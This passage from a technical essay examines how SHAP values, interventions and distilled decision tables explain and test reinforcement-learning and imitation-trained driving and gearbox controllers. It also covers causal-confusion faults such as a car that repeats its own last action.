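| Next two limits and their distances | 33.3 m/s and 150 m for both | +0.16 together |
| Total | | 1.00 (full acceleration) |

The paper attributes the full acceleration mainly to the high speed limit. That seems broadly right, but the numbers are unintuitive at first. A human driver would probably give a single reason, that the car was 42 km/h below the limit. The network has no input for that difference, so the method has to divide it between the car's speed and the speed limit. As a result, the car's speed appears as a reason to slow down even though the car was well below the limit. An engineer comparing the explanation with expected behaviour has to add the two contributions, which gives +0.67.

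The contributions also can't be read as pedal positions, because the base rate plus the contribution of the speed limit comes to 1.53, and the command can't exceed 1. Near this cap, a large contribution doesn't mean that a slightly different input would have changed the command. Readers can't tell from the table whether the car would have accelerated just as hard with a limit of 110 km/h.

The example uses a speed limit of 120 km/h, but Dohmen and colleagues list random limits only up to 100 km/h. If the controller was trained on that range, the largest contribution in the example comes from an input value that was absent from training. Liessner and colleagues advise against testing on unfamiliar combinations of inputs, because the network may not be valid for them, but they do not discuss the 120 km/h limit.

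Additivity can reveal some errors, since a total far from the actual command would indicate a bad approximation. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) describes SHAP values as a faithful account of each input's proportional impact, but a correct total can't establish that. If the approximation wrongly moved 0.5 from one input to another, the total would still be 1.00.

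Standard SHAP also leaves out indirect effects. The car was doing only 78 km/h at 270 metres partly because a lower limit had applied until shortly before, but the table attributes the whole effect to the car's speed. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* compares standard SHAP with causal SHAP, a variant that includes effects passing through another input, on a learned controller for a robot arm. To use causal SHAP, engineers have to specify which inputs influence which others. The direct effect is probably enough for a driver asking why the car is accelerating now, but someone investigating how the car came to be so slow would need the indirect one.

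### A coloured chart of the whole route

Even a one-minute drive has 600 moments, too many to read a table for each, so Liessner and colleagues drew a chart of the entire route, which is about 800 metres long. It has nine graphs stacked above a common distance axis. The top one shows the car's speed against the speed limit, the second shows the command, and the other seven show the inputs. Each input's curve is red where it raised the command, blue where it lowered it and grey where it had little influence. An engineer can explain the command at any point by reading straight down the chart.

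The colour scale runs from −1 to 1, like the command. The contribution of +1.45 at 270 metres is off this scale, so it presumably has the same colour as a contribution of 1.

The authors compared each pattern in the chart with what they knew about driving. The current speed limit had a strong influence in both directions, and its colour turned red when the limit rose at about 250 metres, as one would expect. Reversed colours would have been alarming.

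The distance to the next limit was blue at around 300 metres, where the car was approaching a lower limit, and the authors attribute most of the slowing there to this input. This pattern is more informative because it would help an engineer understand why the car accelerated fully at 270 metres and eased off so soon afterwards. At 270 metres, the 150-metre preview contained no change of limit. The lower limit must have come into range shortly after that, and the controller then responded to it. Accelerating that hard with only 150 metres of preview may be a mistake, but if so, the fault would lie in the preview or the penalties.

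The car's own speed was coloured red over the first 70 metres, when the car was slow, and blue at high speeds. The authors infer that the controller tries to hold a particular average speed, but the colours don't support so specific a conclusion. The method measures contributions relative to an average, so any controller that accelerates less at higher speeds would produce the same colours.

If the car had just been accelerating, the previous acceleration input pushed the command up further. The authors attribute this to the jerk penalty, which discourages sudden changes in acceleration. That explanation is sensible, but the chart alone doesn't rule out others.

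The weakest inference is about the second of the two upcoming speed limits. Its two graphs were mostly grey, and the paper concludes that this information seems less important to the controller. But on this route, two changes of limit never fell within the same 150 metres, so the distance to the second one stayed at 150 metres throughout. The background samples came from the same drive and had the same value, so substituting them changed nothing. The contribution therefore had to be zero, even if the network relies heavily on this input elsewhere. A route with two changes of limit 100 metres apart would have tested this.

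*ReShap* (2026), a study of game-playing controllers, contains an extreme example of the same problem. One of its Ms. Pac-Man controllers took the same action throughout the recorded play, so SHAP gave every input a negligible contribution. An engineer would be wrong to conclude from this that the controller did not use its inputs.

### A sign of misbehaviour, and faults it would miss

Liessner and colleagues propose that a user should compare the contributions with expectations drawn earlier from expert knowledge. For example, a very high speed raising the acceleration command would strongly indicate misbehaviour. This is useful because the engineer commits in advance to what would count as failure, such as the speed graph turning red at the top of its range.

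The test resembles the first section's rule that more speed should never mean more acceleration, but it is weaker. Li and colleagues check slopes, whereas a contribution measures the command relative to an average. Suppose the car's speed contributes −0.8 at 25 m/s and −0.5 at 30 m/s, with everything else unchanged. The controller would command more acceleration at the higher speed, which breaks the rule, but the chart would show no warning because both contributions are negative and therefore blue. An engineer would have to notice that the blue had become paler and work out that no other input had caused this.

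The Dresden group could have tried the proposed test on a faulty controller it already had, the one that Dohmen and colleagues trained without a penalty for speeding. That controller would probably pass. It was trained only to stay close to the limit, whether above or below it, so it should still slow down at speeds far above the limit, and high speed would still show up in blue. The engineer would find the fault in the top graph, which shows the car's speed running above the limit and doesn't use SHAP values.

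Liessner and colleagues did not test whether the colours help people find faults. They print the same route twice, once in plain curves and once with the colours. They could have given the two versions to separate groups of engineers, included some controllers with planted faults, and counted the faults found and the false alarms. Instead, they were the only participants, and they judged their own charts of a controller with no known fault. They also produced most of their explanations after seeing the patterns, and the paper lists no predictions made beforehand. A person who knows the four penalties can find a reason for almost any pattern, including one caused by a defect.

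The researchers conclude that domain knowledge can logically explain the contributions, which supports their plausibility. The case for faithfulness rests on the Shapley calculation, which uses the real network, and on how well DeepSHAP approximates that calculation. They did not test faithfulness by changing an input and comparing the new command with the one they expected from the chart. In a simulator, they could easily have lowered the limit at 270 metres from 120 to 80 km/h, for instance, and checked whether the car stopped accelerating.

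Liessner and colleagues cite a 2019 study that used SHAP to explain learned traffic lights. The explanations gave insight into the policy, but some were unintuitive. An unintuitive explanation might be a mistake by SHAP or a correct description of a strange policy, and only a rerun can show which. An engineer who dismisses it as a quirk of SHAP could miss a real fault.

### Following another car

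LongiControl has no traffic, so it can't show whether the method works when a car brakes for other vehicles, the most common reason to brake. Atakishiyev and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which Cui and colleagues applied SHAP to a car-following controller. The controller has five inputs: the distance to the car in front, the forward speed of each car and, judging by the labels, the sideways speed of each. It chooses one of three actions, "Slower", "Idle" and "Faster". It is rewarded for driving fast, keeping a safe distance and avoiding a collision.

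With three possible actions, the researchers needed a separate explanation for each. The same three inputs mattered most for every action: the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front, and the distance between them. The time-gap law uses the same three quantities, so the network had apparently learned to rely on the information that engineers have long used. The two sideways speeds had little effect, and Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that designers could remove them and use the importance scores to adjust the reward.

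The match with the time-gap law is reassuring, but a ranking by importance is a weak check because it doesn't show the direction of each input's effect. A controller that accelerated when the gap was short could have the same top three inputs. To detect this fault, an engineer has to see whether a short distance favours "Slower" or "Faster", which the colours in the Dresden chart would show.

Removing the sideways speeds could also be a mistake. In a car-following task, the car in front may rarely change lanes, so its sideways speed would hardly vary and couldn't get a high importance score. On a real motorway, this input could be the first sign that another car is cutting in. The low score may therefore reflect the driving in the test, just as the grey graphs in the Dresden chart reflected a route without two close speed limits. Before removing an input, a designer should test it in situations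 where it ought to matter.

The same five researchers published a paper titled *An Explainable Q-Learning Method for Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Vehicles* in 2025.

Another way to get the overall picture is to fit a readable model to the network. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes Carbone's 2020 comparison of three methods on a learned controller for a car's motion: SHAP, a related method called LIME, and linear model trees, which divide situations into groups and fit a simple formula to each. SHAP helped to analyse the controller's behaviour, but it did not give the overall view of the policy that the trees gave. More accurate trees, however, were larger and harder to read. According to Saulières, Carbone also suggested that SHAP and the trees captured similar relationships between inputs. Such agreement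 is better evidence than a single plausible chart, because two different methods are less likely to make the same error.

### Checks on more recent controllers

Developers still train speed controllers in much the same way. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses DDPG and a newer algorithm, with a reward that covers time to collision, following distance, traffic lights, speed limits, the different response to accelerating and braking, and jerk. The researchers tested the controller behind real and simulated lead vehicles that were not in its training. The reward has six goals instead of four, which would give an engineer even more ways to rationalise a pattern after seeing it.

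*Energy-Efficient Driving for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Environment via Explainable Reinforcement Learning* includes SHAP in a speed controller for roads where a second learned policy controls the traffic lights. One of the car's inputs is the state of the traffic-light controller. A SHAP value could correctly attribute the car's braking to that input, but an engineer would then have to explain the traffic-light controller to find out why the light was about to change.

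SHAP also explains one moment at a time, but a learned controller may act now to prepare for something several seconds away. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) addresses this problem for traffic-light control, in a simulation where a human operator decides whether to follow or override a learned controller's recommendation. Its method also describes what is likely to happen next, and the researchers built a disruption scenario to show what single-moment attribution leaves out. The equivalent for a car would be an explanation such as "slowing now to reach the 50 km/h zone without braking hard", which a supervisor could check a few seconds later.

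The most thorough recent checks combine SHAP with tests that rerun the controller on altered inputs and record how its output responds. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP with sensitivity and perturbation tests of this kind on a learned controller for industrial air compressors, and found its policy physically plausible. The procedure would transfer easily to cars, and it includes the tests that the Dresden study lacks.

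*ReShap* uses SHAP to build readable policies for games, then asks participants to rate how clear and trustworthy those policies are. These ratings can help a designer choose between two displays, but they don't measure whether anyone can find a defect. Participants could rate a description highly because it is clear, even if the controller it describes is faulty.

Another approach explains a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions, instead of the network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a shield to a simulated motorway car that must keep a safe distance of 20 metres, then turns the shield into decision trees that a person can read. With two lanes and variable speed, the shield's full policy has a size of 3,553. A single tree reduces this to 113, and splitting the explanation into two levels gives trees with average sizes of 9 and 33. With three lanes,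 the full policy grows to 232,216, but the trees at the two levels still average only 57 and 45. An engineer could use such a tree to find out why the shield stopped the car from accelerating. If the shield permitted both braking and coasting, though, the tree would not explain why the network selected braking.

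## A braking fault that a sensible-looking explanation can hide

In the Dresden chart, recent acceleration pushed the command towards more acceleration, which Liessner and colleagues attributed to the penalty for jerk. But a car trained to imitate an expert driver can produce the same pattern if it has wrongly learned to repeat its own last action. Such a car can drive smoothly until it stops, and then fail to start again.

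### How imitation teaches a car to repeat itself

An imitation-trained network scores well if it predicts the expert driver's next action, which is usually the same as the last one. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while the car records ten frames a second. The driver stays still in 299 of the 300 frames and pulls away in the last. A network that repeats the previous action gets 99.7% of the frames right without using the traffic light.

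The one mistake has no consequences on the recording, because the next frame still shows what the driver did. On the road, the next frame depends on what the network did. If the car stays still when the light turns green, the next input again shows a stationary car, and the network again outputs no throttle.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this fault. In the inertia problem, the network receives the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, it receives a history of observations and learns to repeat its previous action. Both are cases of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

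de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the idea with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly, but it is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to use the pedestrian in front of the car instead, and it drives better with less information.

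### The experiments of 2019

de Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard control tasks: a car climbing a hill, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained one network on the normal inputs and another that also received the previous action, which in the games was a number drawn on the screen. Both predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But the network with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In the game Pong it predicted the expert better than the other network and played worse.

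For driving, they cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3 on average). This fits causal confusion, but nobody altered the history to see whether the network was copying it. Guo and colleagues mention a rival account that attributes such failures to feedback, in which a car's small errors carry it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

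Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the inertia problem in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their network received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and it learned to imitate a program with full knowledge of the simulated town. They attributed a failed drive to inertia if the car had stood still for at least eight seconds without using the throttle before it failed. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of these failures rose with the amount of data. Extra recordings contain the same long waits, so they strengthen the misleading link between standing still and not accelerating.

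The network needs the speed input to determine when to accelerate or brake, so the researchers kept it and made the network also predict the car's speed from the image. This pushes the image-processing layers to pick up visual cues to speed, such as open road or a green light, and makes the network less dependent on the speed input. The table shows the percentage of drives that reached their goal in time without a collision.

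| Traffic | Training town, without speed prediction | Training town, with it | New town and weather, without it | New town and weather, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The largest gain came in the new town when its streets had no other road users to stop for. In regular traffic there, the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. Some cars still got stuck, and Codevilla and colleagues call the method "not a final solution".

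Of two networks that differed only in the random seed used in training, one collided with other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time more often and tended to stop even when there was no hazard. Retraining on the same recordings with a different seed can therefore introduce unnecessary stops.

### Later remedies

de Haan and colleagues proposed their own cure. They trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, let it drive with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. In Pong and one other game, it restored the performance of a network that had never seen the previous action. But the method needs trial runs, which would be dangerous in a real car, and the team had tested it only on simple tasks with a misleading input added on purpose.

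Later researchers tried to avoid these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes from the start that the previous action causes the problem, which allows training from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, start the system in states they choose to find out which inputs they can safely hide from the network. They tried this on two small control problems, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to direct the network's attention to the relevant parts of the image. It also improves an older method, OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training.

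These remedies have not eliminated the fault. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that end-to-end driving models still tend to "drive by inertia", and proposes an architecture that processes the scene separately from the car's own motion. Guo and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that any of the specific fixes works on another instance of causal confusion. The general remedy is to ask an expert what to do in the situations that the network's own driving leads to, which is expensive.

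### One chart, two controllers

Two simple controllers show why an expert could misread this fault. Both issue ten commands a second and take as inputs the previous acceleration and the acceleration that the road ahead requires. The comfort controller limits jerk by moving towards the required acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s² per command. The copying controller repeats the previous acceleration, whatever the road requires.

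Suppose the car is pulling away at a steady 2 m/s² on a clear road where 2 m/s² is the appropriate acceleration. The Shapley values below use coasting, where both inputs are zero, as the baseline.

| | Comfort controller | Copying controller |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Contribution of previous acceleration | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| Contribution of the road ahead | +0.2 | 0 |
| First command after previous acceleration is reset to 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
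| Tenth command after the reset | 2.0 | 0 |

On a coloured chart, previous acceleration would be deep red for both controllers. An engineer who knows that the designers penalised jerk could reasonably attribute this to the penalty, but would be right about only one of the controllers. Both sets of contributions are exact, so a more accurate calculation wouldn't help. The Dresden controller probably doesn't have the fault, because it learned by trial and error under a reward that penalised slow driving, but the engineer couldn't rule the fault out from its chart alone.

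The last two rows of the table show a test that distinguishes the two controllers. The engineer keeps the clear road, sets the previous acceleration to zero and watches the command. A single rerun barely distinguishes them, since commands of 0.2 and 0 are easy to confuse in a noisy network. If the engineer feeds each command back as the next "previous acceleration", the difference becomes obvious within a second, because the comfort controller pulls away while the copying controller stays still indefinitely.

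A second intervention keeps the past action fixed and changes the scene. If a pedestrian steps out and the car must brake at 6 m/s², the copying controller keeps accelerating. The comfort controller brakes, but it changes acceleration by only 0.2 m/s² per command, so it takes four seconds to go from +2 to −6 m/s². A preference for smoothness is therefore harmless only if the controller abandons it in an emergency, and an engineer should also test whether it does.

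An engineer can test a network like the one Codevilla and colleagues trained by changing only the speed input. The engineer gives the network an image of a green light and an empty road, first with a speed of zero and then with 10 km/h. A single image is compatible with either speed, and a sound controller should accelerate in both cases. If the network accelerates only at 10 km/h, the zero speed input is keeping the car stopped. The test is harder with a network that receives several past frames, because those frames show how the car was moving. The engineer then has to render a new sequence of frames that matches the changed speed, or restart the simulated car from a different state.

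*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a similar intervention on a driving model in CARLA. In one scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the model's car, and the researchers move the model's car progressively closer to it. At first the model lowers its target speed as the distance shrinks, as expected. Below six metres, it predicts normal driving at 36 km/h, which would cause a collision.

This model doesn't receive its car's speed, an input that can mislead a driving model, so it can't have the usual inertia problem. But the researchers link its failure to the missing speed, because the model can't tell whether its car has already stopped. The simulator also triggers the parked car according to the approaching car's speed, so the model may have learned how the scripted scene usually unfolds.

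These teams found the faults by letting the models drive or by altering the scene. None of them showed engineers charts of a faulty car, so it is unknown how often an expert would mistake copying for comfort.

### When Shapley values misdescribe a policy

Shapley values depend on the situations chosen for comparison. The earlier braking example used the law

$$\text{command} = 0.1 \times (\text{gap} - 30) + 0.5 \times \text{relative speed}$$

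with a gap of 20 metres and a car ahead that was 4 m/s slower. Suppose the engineer now draws the comparison from denser traffic, where the average gap is 20 metres instead of 30.

| | Average gap 30 m | Average gap 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0 | −1.0 |
| Contribution of the gap | −1.0 | 0 |
| Contribution of relative speed | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Command | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The controller and its command are the same, but the gap's contribution is now part of the base rate and no longer appears separately. The second column correctly explains why the car brakes harder than it usually does in dense traffic, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the short gap matters at all. The engineer can find out by rerunning the controller with a 30-metre gap, which reduces the braking from 3.0 to 2.0 m/s² regardless of the comparison chosen.

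This can hide the inertia fault completely. If engineers use a recording of a car stuck at a green light as the background, the speed never varies. Speed then gets a contribution of exactly zero, like the distance to the second upcoming limit in the Dresden chart, even if speed is the reason the car won't move.

Another problem is that standard SHAP treats inputs as independent even when they vary together, so it may combine values that can't occur together. For example, it could combine a speed of zero for the car itself with a relative speed of −20 m/s, which would mean the vehicle ahead is reversing at 72 km/h. The network was not trained on such situations, so its output there is little evidence of how it normally drives.

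*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) mainly uses an alternative that fills in unknown inputs only with values that fit the known ones. This avoids impossible combinations, but it can give credit to an input the policy never uses. In one example, a car follows road signs that show the direction and distance to its destination. The sign at the first junction points right and gives 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. But the distance alone identifies the junction, and therefore which way the car will turn, so the method gives distance and direction equal credit.

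The standard method is better for finding a copying fault because it always gives zero credit to an input the policy doesn't use. The alternative could give the dashboard light a large share of the credit even in a car without the fault, because the light and the braking occur together. Neither version replaces an intervention. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms, and that an explanation built on them is a hypothesis to be checked.

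The SHAP calculation also introduces errors. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues measured how many background samples SHAP needs on six simulated tasks: a moon lander and five walking or swimming robots, with 8 to 27 inputs. They measured error against SHAP values computed from 1,000 background samples. With randomly chosen samples, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. For the lander, their fitted curve gives a typical error of about 0.23 standard deviations of the action with 5 samples and 0.05 with 100. Choosing representative samples by clustering reduced the 100-sample figure to about 0.01.

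They judge even five samples to be enough, which helps engineers with limited computing time. But the samples and the reference came from the same recorded runs, so the experiment shows that a small sample can stand in for a large one, not whether those runs were the right comparison. Even a thousand samples taken while the car was stuck would give its speed a contribution of zero.

When there are many inputs, researchers often train a second network to estimate the Shapley values. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, did this in stages for a code-breaking game and found that errors in one stage made the next less accurate. In a version with eight inputs and 53 situations, they could compare the estimates with exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. In a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion situations, training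 converged just as reliably, but calculating the exact values was infeasible. A low training error in the larger version shows only that the last network reproduces the estimates it was trained on.

### Explaining an action and explaining its outcome

An input can determine what a car does without affecting how well the drive goes. In the road-sign example, both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the arrow explains why the car turns right but contributes nothing to its total reward. At the second junction, the wrong turn takes the car off the map. Beechey and colleagues give a reward of 10 for arriving and subtract 1 for each turn, so a car that follows the arrow there earns 9, while a car that turns at random earns 4 on average. For a car that uses only the arrow, the arrow contributes 5 to the outcome.

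They distinguish both of these from a third target, a critic network's prediction of future reward. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted result is the same in every position and no square contributes to it. But the player must still block the opponent's line to avoid losing. Likewise, a chart computed from the critic could be blank even when the policy depends heavily on its inputs.

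The stuck car shows why the difference matters for braking. Withholding a little throttle for a tenth of a second hardly changes anything, so the zero speed may contribute little to a single command. But the car is in the same situation at the next step, and the controller withholds throttle again. An explanation of the outcome should reveal this, because it is computed by changing the policy every time the car is in that situation and comparing whole drives.

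Engelhardt and colleagues measured how closely an input's influence on the controller's actions matches its influence on the reward. They ranked the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values, then fixed each input in turn at its average value and ran 100 episodes. If the two matched, fixing the highest-ranked inputs would reduce the reward most, and the correlation between SHAP importance and the remaining reward would be close to −1.

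| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.909 |
| Moon lander | −0.829 |
| Two-legged walker | −0.687 |
| Four-legged "ant" | −0.557 |
| Running "cheetah" | −0.530 |
| One-legged hopper | −0.036 |

In several tasks, the robot fell over when the researchers removed an input that SHAP had ranked low. The ranking was no use for the hopper, which collapsed whichever input it lost. Removing several inputs together also often caused a complete breakdown, even when each had seemed dispensable on its own. A car could likewise have inputs that barely affect normal driving but prevent a rare disaster.

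They also caution against reading sudden jumps in a SHAP curve as changes in importance. If the command switches from full throttle to hard braking, the contributions must add up to the new command, so an influential input's contribution has to jump too, even though the input may matter just as much as before.

### Testing an explanation by removing the cause it gives

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) presents a more complete set of intervention tests for a simulated driving agent. It explains the agent's actions using training events instead of inputs. A typical explanation is that the car brakes and steers left here because it once drove straight on in the same situation and left the road.

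The agent drives in CARLA and chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedal inputs every 0.2 seconds. Its policy is a table, not a neural network. The table holds a value for every action in every situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Training adjusts these values one at a time, and the researchers logged every adjustment. Replaying the log reproduces the table exactly, so the researchers can leave out a single event and see which action the agent would have chosen without it.

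They first replayed the final stage of training without any of its bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or passing too close to an object. The original agent had completed its route from 33 of 40 test starts, and the replayed one from none. In another replay, they kept the bad experiences but deleted the penalties for them, and the agent again failed every time. In three of the six training stages, though, neither change made much difference.

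They then looked for the smallest group of bad experiences behind particular decisions. They chose 47 decisions where the original agent acted differently from a replayed agent that was about to fail, and tested each explanation in three ways.

- Foil reproduction: the foil is the action that the failing agent took instead. If the explanation is right, the original agent should switch to exactly this action once the replay leaves out the bad experiences or their penalties. It did so in 46 of the 47 cases, and in 25 cases a single experience was enough.
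- Specificity: removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences should change nothing, and it never did. This is a weak test for an agent with a table, because most entries have no effect on one another. Removing ordinary, unpenalised experiences of the foil in the same situation changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so bad experiences were not always the whole explanation.
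- Behavioural relevance: the changed decision should also change the drive. The researchers let a failing agent drive up to the critical moment and then handed control to the original agent, which reached the goal in 3 of 9 cases. Without the experiences named in the explanation, it failed in all nine. In the other six cases, the handover came one to four decisions before the car left the road, too late for the original agent to recover.

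The method can trace a decision to a single event in training. At one junction, the agent preferred braking and steering left to accelerating straight ahead, by a margin of 6.14. In training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead there and left the road. Without that event, the margin became −1.49 and the agent would have accelerated. With the event but without its penalty, the margin was 0.48 and the agent would still have braked. The penalty therefore accounts for about three quarters of the event's effect. A developer can look up the episode to check whether the lesson was sensible.

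The first test gives the strongest result, but 46 out of 47 is less impressive than it sounds because many of the agent's choices on the full route were near ties. The typical gap between the best two actions was 0.009, so a small change could easily alter the agent's choice. The researchers trained each stage only once, and nine handovers are too few to establish how often an explanation affects the drive. Exact replay isn't available for a neural network. Each adjustment changes weights that many situations share, so Irfan and colleagues expect that developers would have to estimate the effect of removing an event and check the estimate separately.

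The tests are easier to transfer than the method. Suppose a car is standing at a green light and a SHAP chart attributes the lack of throttle to its zero speed. If the chart is right, raising the speed input should make the network press the accelerator, and changing an input shown in grey should not. The engineer can then hold the speed input at the higher value for a second or two in a simulator before restoring the real value. If the car keeps driving, the zero speed was keeping it at the light.

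## A gear-shift policy rewritten as a table engineers can read

The tests in the last section depend on reruns because nobody can read a network. Engineers can avoid this problem by training a network, fitting a simpler policy that copies it, and putting only the copy in the car. *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in simulation to the controller that selects gears in an automatic gearbox. The team included engineers from the car-parts supplier Bosch. The controller doesn't press a pedal, but its choice of gear affects how strongly the car accelerates and how much fuel it burns.

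### Training the network

In the simulator, a model driver works the accelerator and brake to follow a prescribed speed curve. Twice a second, the network receives the car's speed, the engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal, and selects a gear from 0 to 8. The reward is

$$R(t) = -\alpha\,|v_{\text{ref}}(t) - v_{\text{act}}(t)| \;-\; F(t)$$

where v_ref is the speed on the curve, v_act the car's actual speed and F the fuel burned since the last decision. The weight α lies between 0.1 and 1, and a higher value favours accurate speed over saving fuel. The reward contains nothing about comfort or wear on the gearbox.

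The policy was trained on FTP-75, a standard US test cycle with a lot of speeding up and slowing down. The benchmark was the simulator's built-in gear map, which the simulator's makers had already optimised for fuel economy on the same cycle.

The researchers judged each policy by its miles per gallon and its speed faults. A fault occurs when the car spends more than a second over 2 km/h above or below the curve. The official test procedure allows ten faults per cycle.

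The researchers had first tried to learn a table directly by trial and error. This needed more training than a network because each entry had to settle separately, and they had to choose the thresholds by hand in advance.

### From network to tree to table

To copy a trained network, the researchers took 100 values of each input and recorded the gear the network selected for each of the million combinations. They fitted a decision tree to these records. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the speed at most 39.54 km/h?", that leads to an answer, here a gear. Its depth is the maximum number of questions needed to reach an answer. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven questions and eight answers.

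To turn the tree into a look-up table, they divided the range of each input at every threshold that the tree uses for it. If input *i* has N_i thresholds, the number of entries is

$$S = \prod_i (N_i + 1)$$

Their main example has two thresholds for speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, so it has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. Many neighbouring entries contain the same gear, and the whole table reduces to seven rules:

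| Speed (km/h) | Accelerator pedal | Engine speed (rpm) | Gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.45 | Any | Up to 2,091 | 2 |
| 20.45 to 39.54 | Any | Up to 2,091 | 6 |
| Up to 39.54 | Any | Above 2,091 | 3 |
| Above 39.54 | Up to half | Up to 3,667 | 8 |
| Above 39.54 | Up to half | Above 3,667 | 5 |
| Above 39.54 | More than half | Up to 3,485 | 6 |
| Above 39.54 | More than half | Above 3,485 | 4 |

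One of the seven thresholds, at 3,545 rpm, has no effect, because the gears on either side of it are the same. The sampling may be partly responsible, because a million evenly spaced combinations include many that a car can hardly be in, such as 120 km/h with the engine idling, and a small tree can use up thresholds on them. Laflamme and colleagues chose even sampling so that the copy would not be tailored to the situations in the training cycle. *ReShap* instead samples only situations that its game-playing controllers reach.

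The table grows much faster than the tree. A tree of depth 6 can have 63 thresholds, and if they are spread evenly over the three inputs, the table has 22³, or 10,648, entries. An engineer could still look up any single decision but could hardly review the whole table.

### What the copy costs

| Gear policy | Miles per gallon on FTP-75 | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| 30-entry table | 40.88 | 0 |
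| Benchmark map | 38.76 | 8 |

The network improves fuel economy by 20% over the benchmark, while the table improves it by 5%, only about a quarter as much. Errors in copying the network reduced the table's fuel economy, but this loss is partly offset because the table follows the speed curve more closely than the network does.

The table's result is also a favourable one, because Laflamme and colleagues trained 34 networks, copied each with trees of depth 1 to 20, and picked the smallest tree that beat the benchmark. The trees matched their networks' fuel economy reliably only from a depth of about 9. Shallower trees sometimes did as well, but their results varied more. The comparison also omits trees with more than ten faults, because a car that falls behind the speed curve can have misleadingly good fuel economy.

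The researchers then ran the policies on ten other standard cycles without retraining. These included New York stop-and-go traffic, motorway driving and a Japanese emissions test. One of them, a city cycle, is part of FTP-75. Trees of depth 6 behaved much like the networks. Trees of depth 3 generally used more fuel, and their fault counts varied more. All the learned policies did worst on the two cycles with the most high-speed driving, which differ most from the training cycle.

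The effect of these losses depends on whether the table replaces the network or only explains it. About 240 seconds into FTP-75, the 30-entry table shifts down to fifth gear, while the network stays in eighth. Because the table controls the gearbox, it explains the shift exactly, but the car does make this odd downshift. If the network controlled the gearbox and the table only explained it, the car would drive as well as before, but the explanation would be false at that moment.

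As with the networks that copied a commercial cruise control, how often a copy matches the original controller is a poor guide to how well it will drive. *ReShap* compares two copies of a controller for a moon-landing game. A decision tree chose the same action as the controller in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% of the controller's score. A copy based on weighted sums of the inputs matched the controller less often, in 73.0% of situations, but earned 198.4% of its score. A few errors at critical moments can outweigh many correct decisions, so engineers have to let a copy drive before they can judge it.

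The version tested also has to be the one people will read. *ReShap* prints its trees only to depth 3 for legibility but reports scores for the full trees. Laflamme and colleagues avoid this problem because their 30-entry table is the complete policy. They also put the table back into the original simulation, where the software consults it every 2 milliseconds instead of every half second.

### Finding the odd entry

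Control engineers already spend much of their time adjusting look-up tables in engine and gearbox software, so they can test this one with methods they know. They can review every entry and run the car just below and just above each threshold. If the gearbox makes a strange shift, they can use the log to find the entry that caused it and correct that entry without affecting the others. Retraining a network to fix one shift may also change other shifts. A table also needs very little computing power.

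Laflamme and colleagues also say that the safety standard ISO 26262 does not account for machine learning, and they treat neural networks as prohibited in this software. That seems too strong as a general rule, since some cars on the road already use neural networks to drive.

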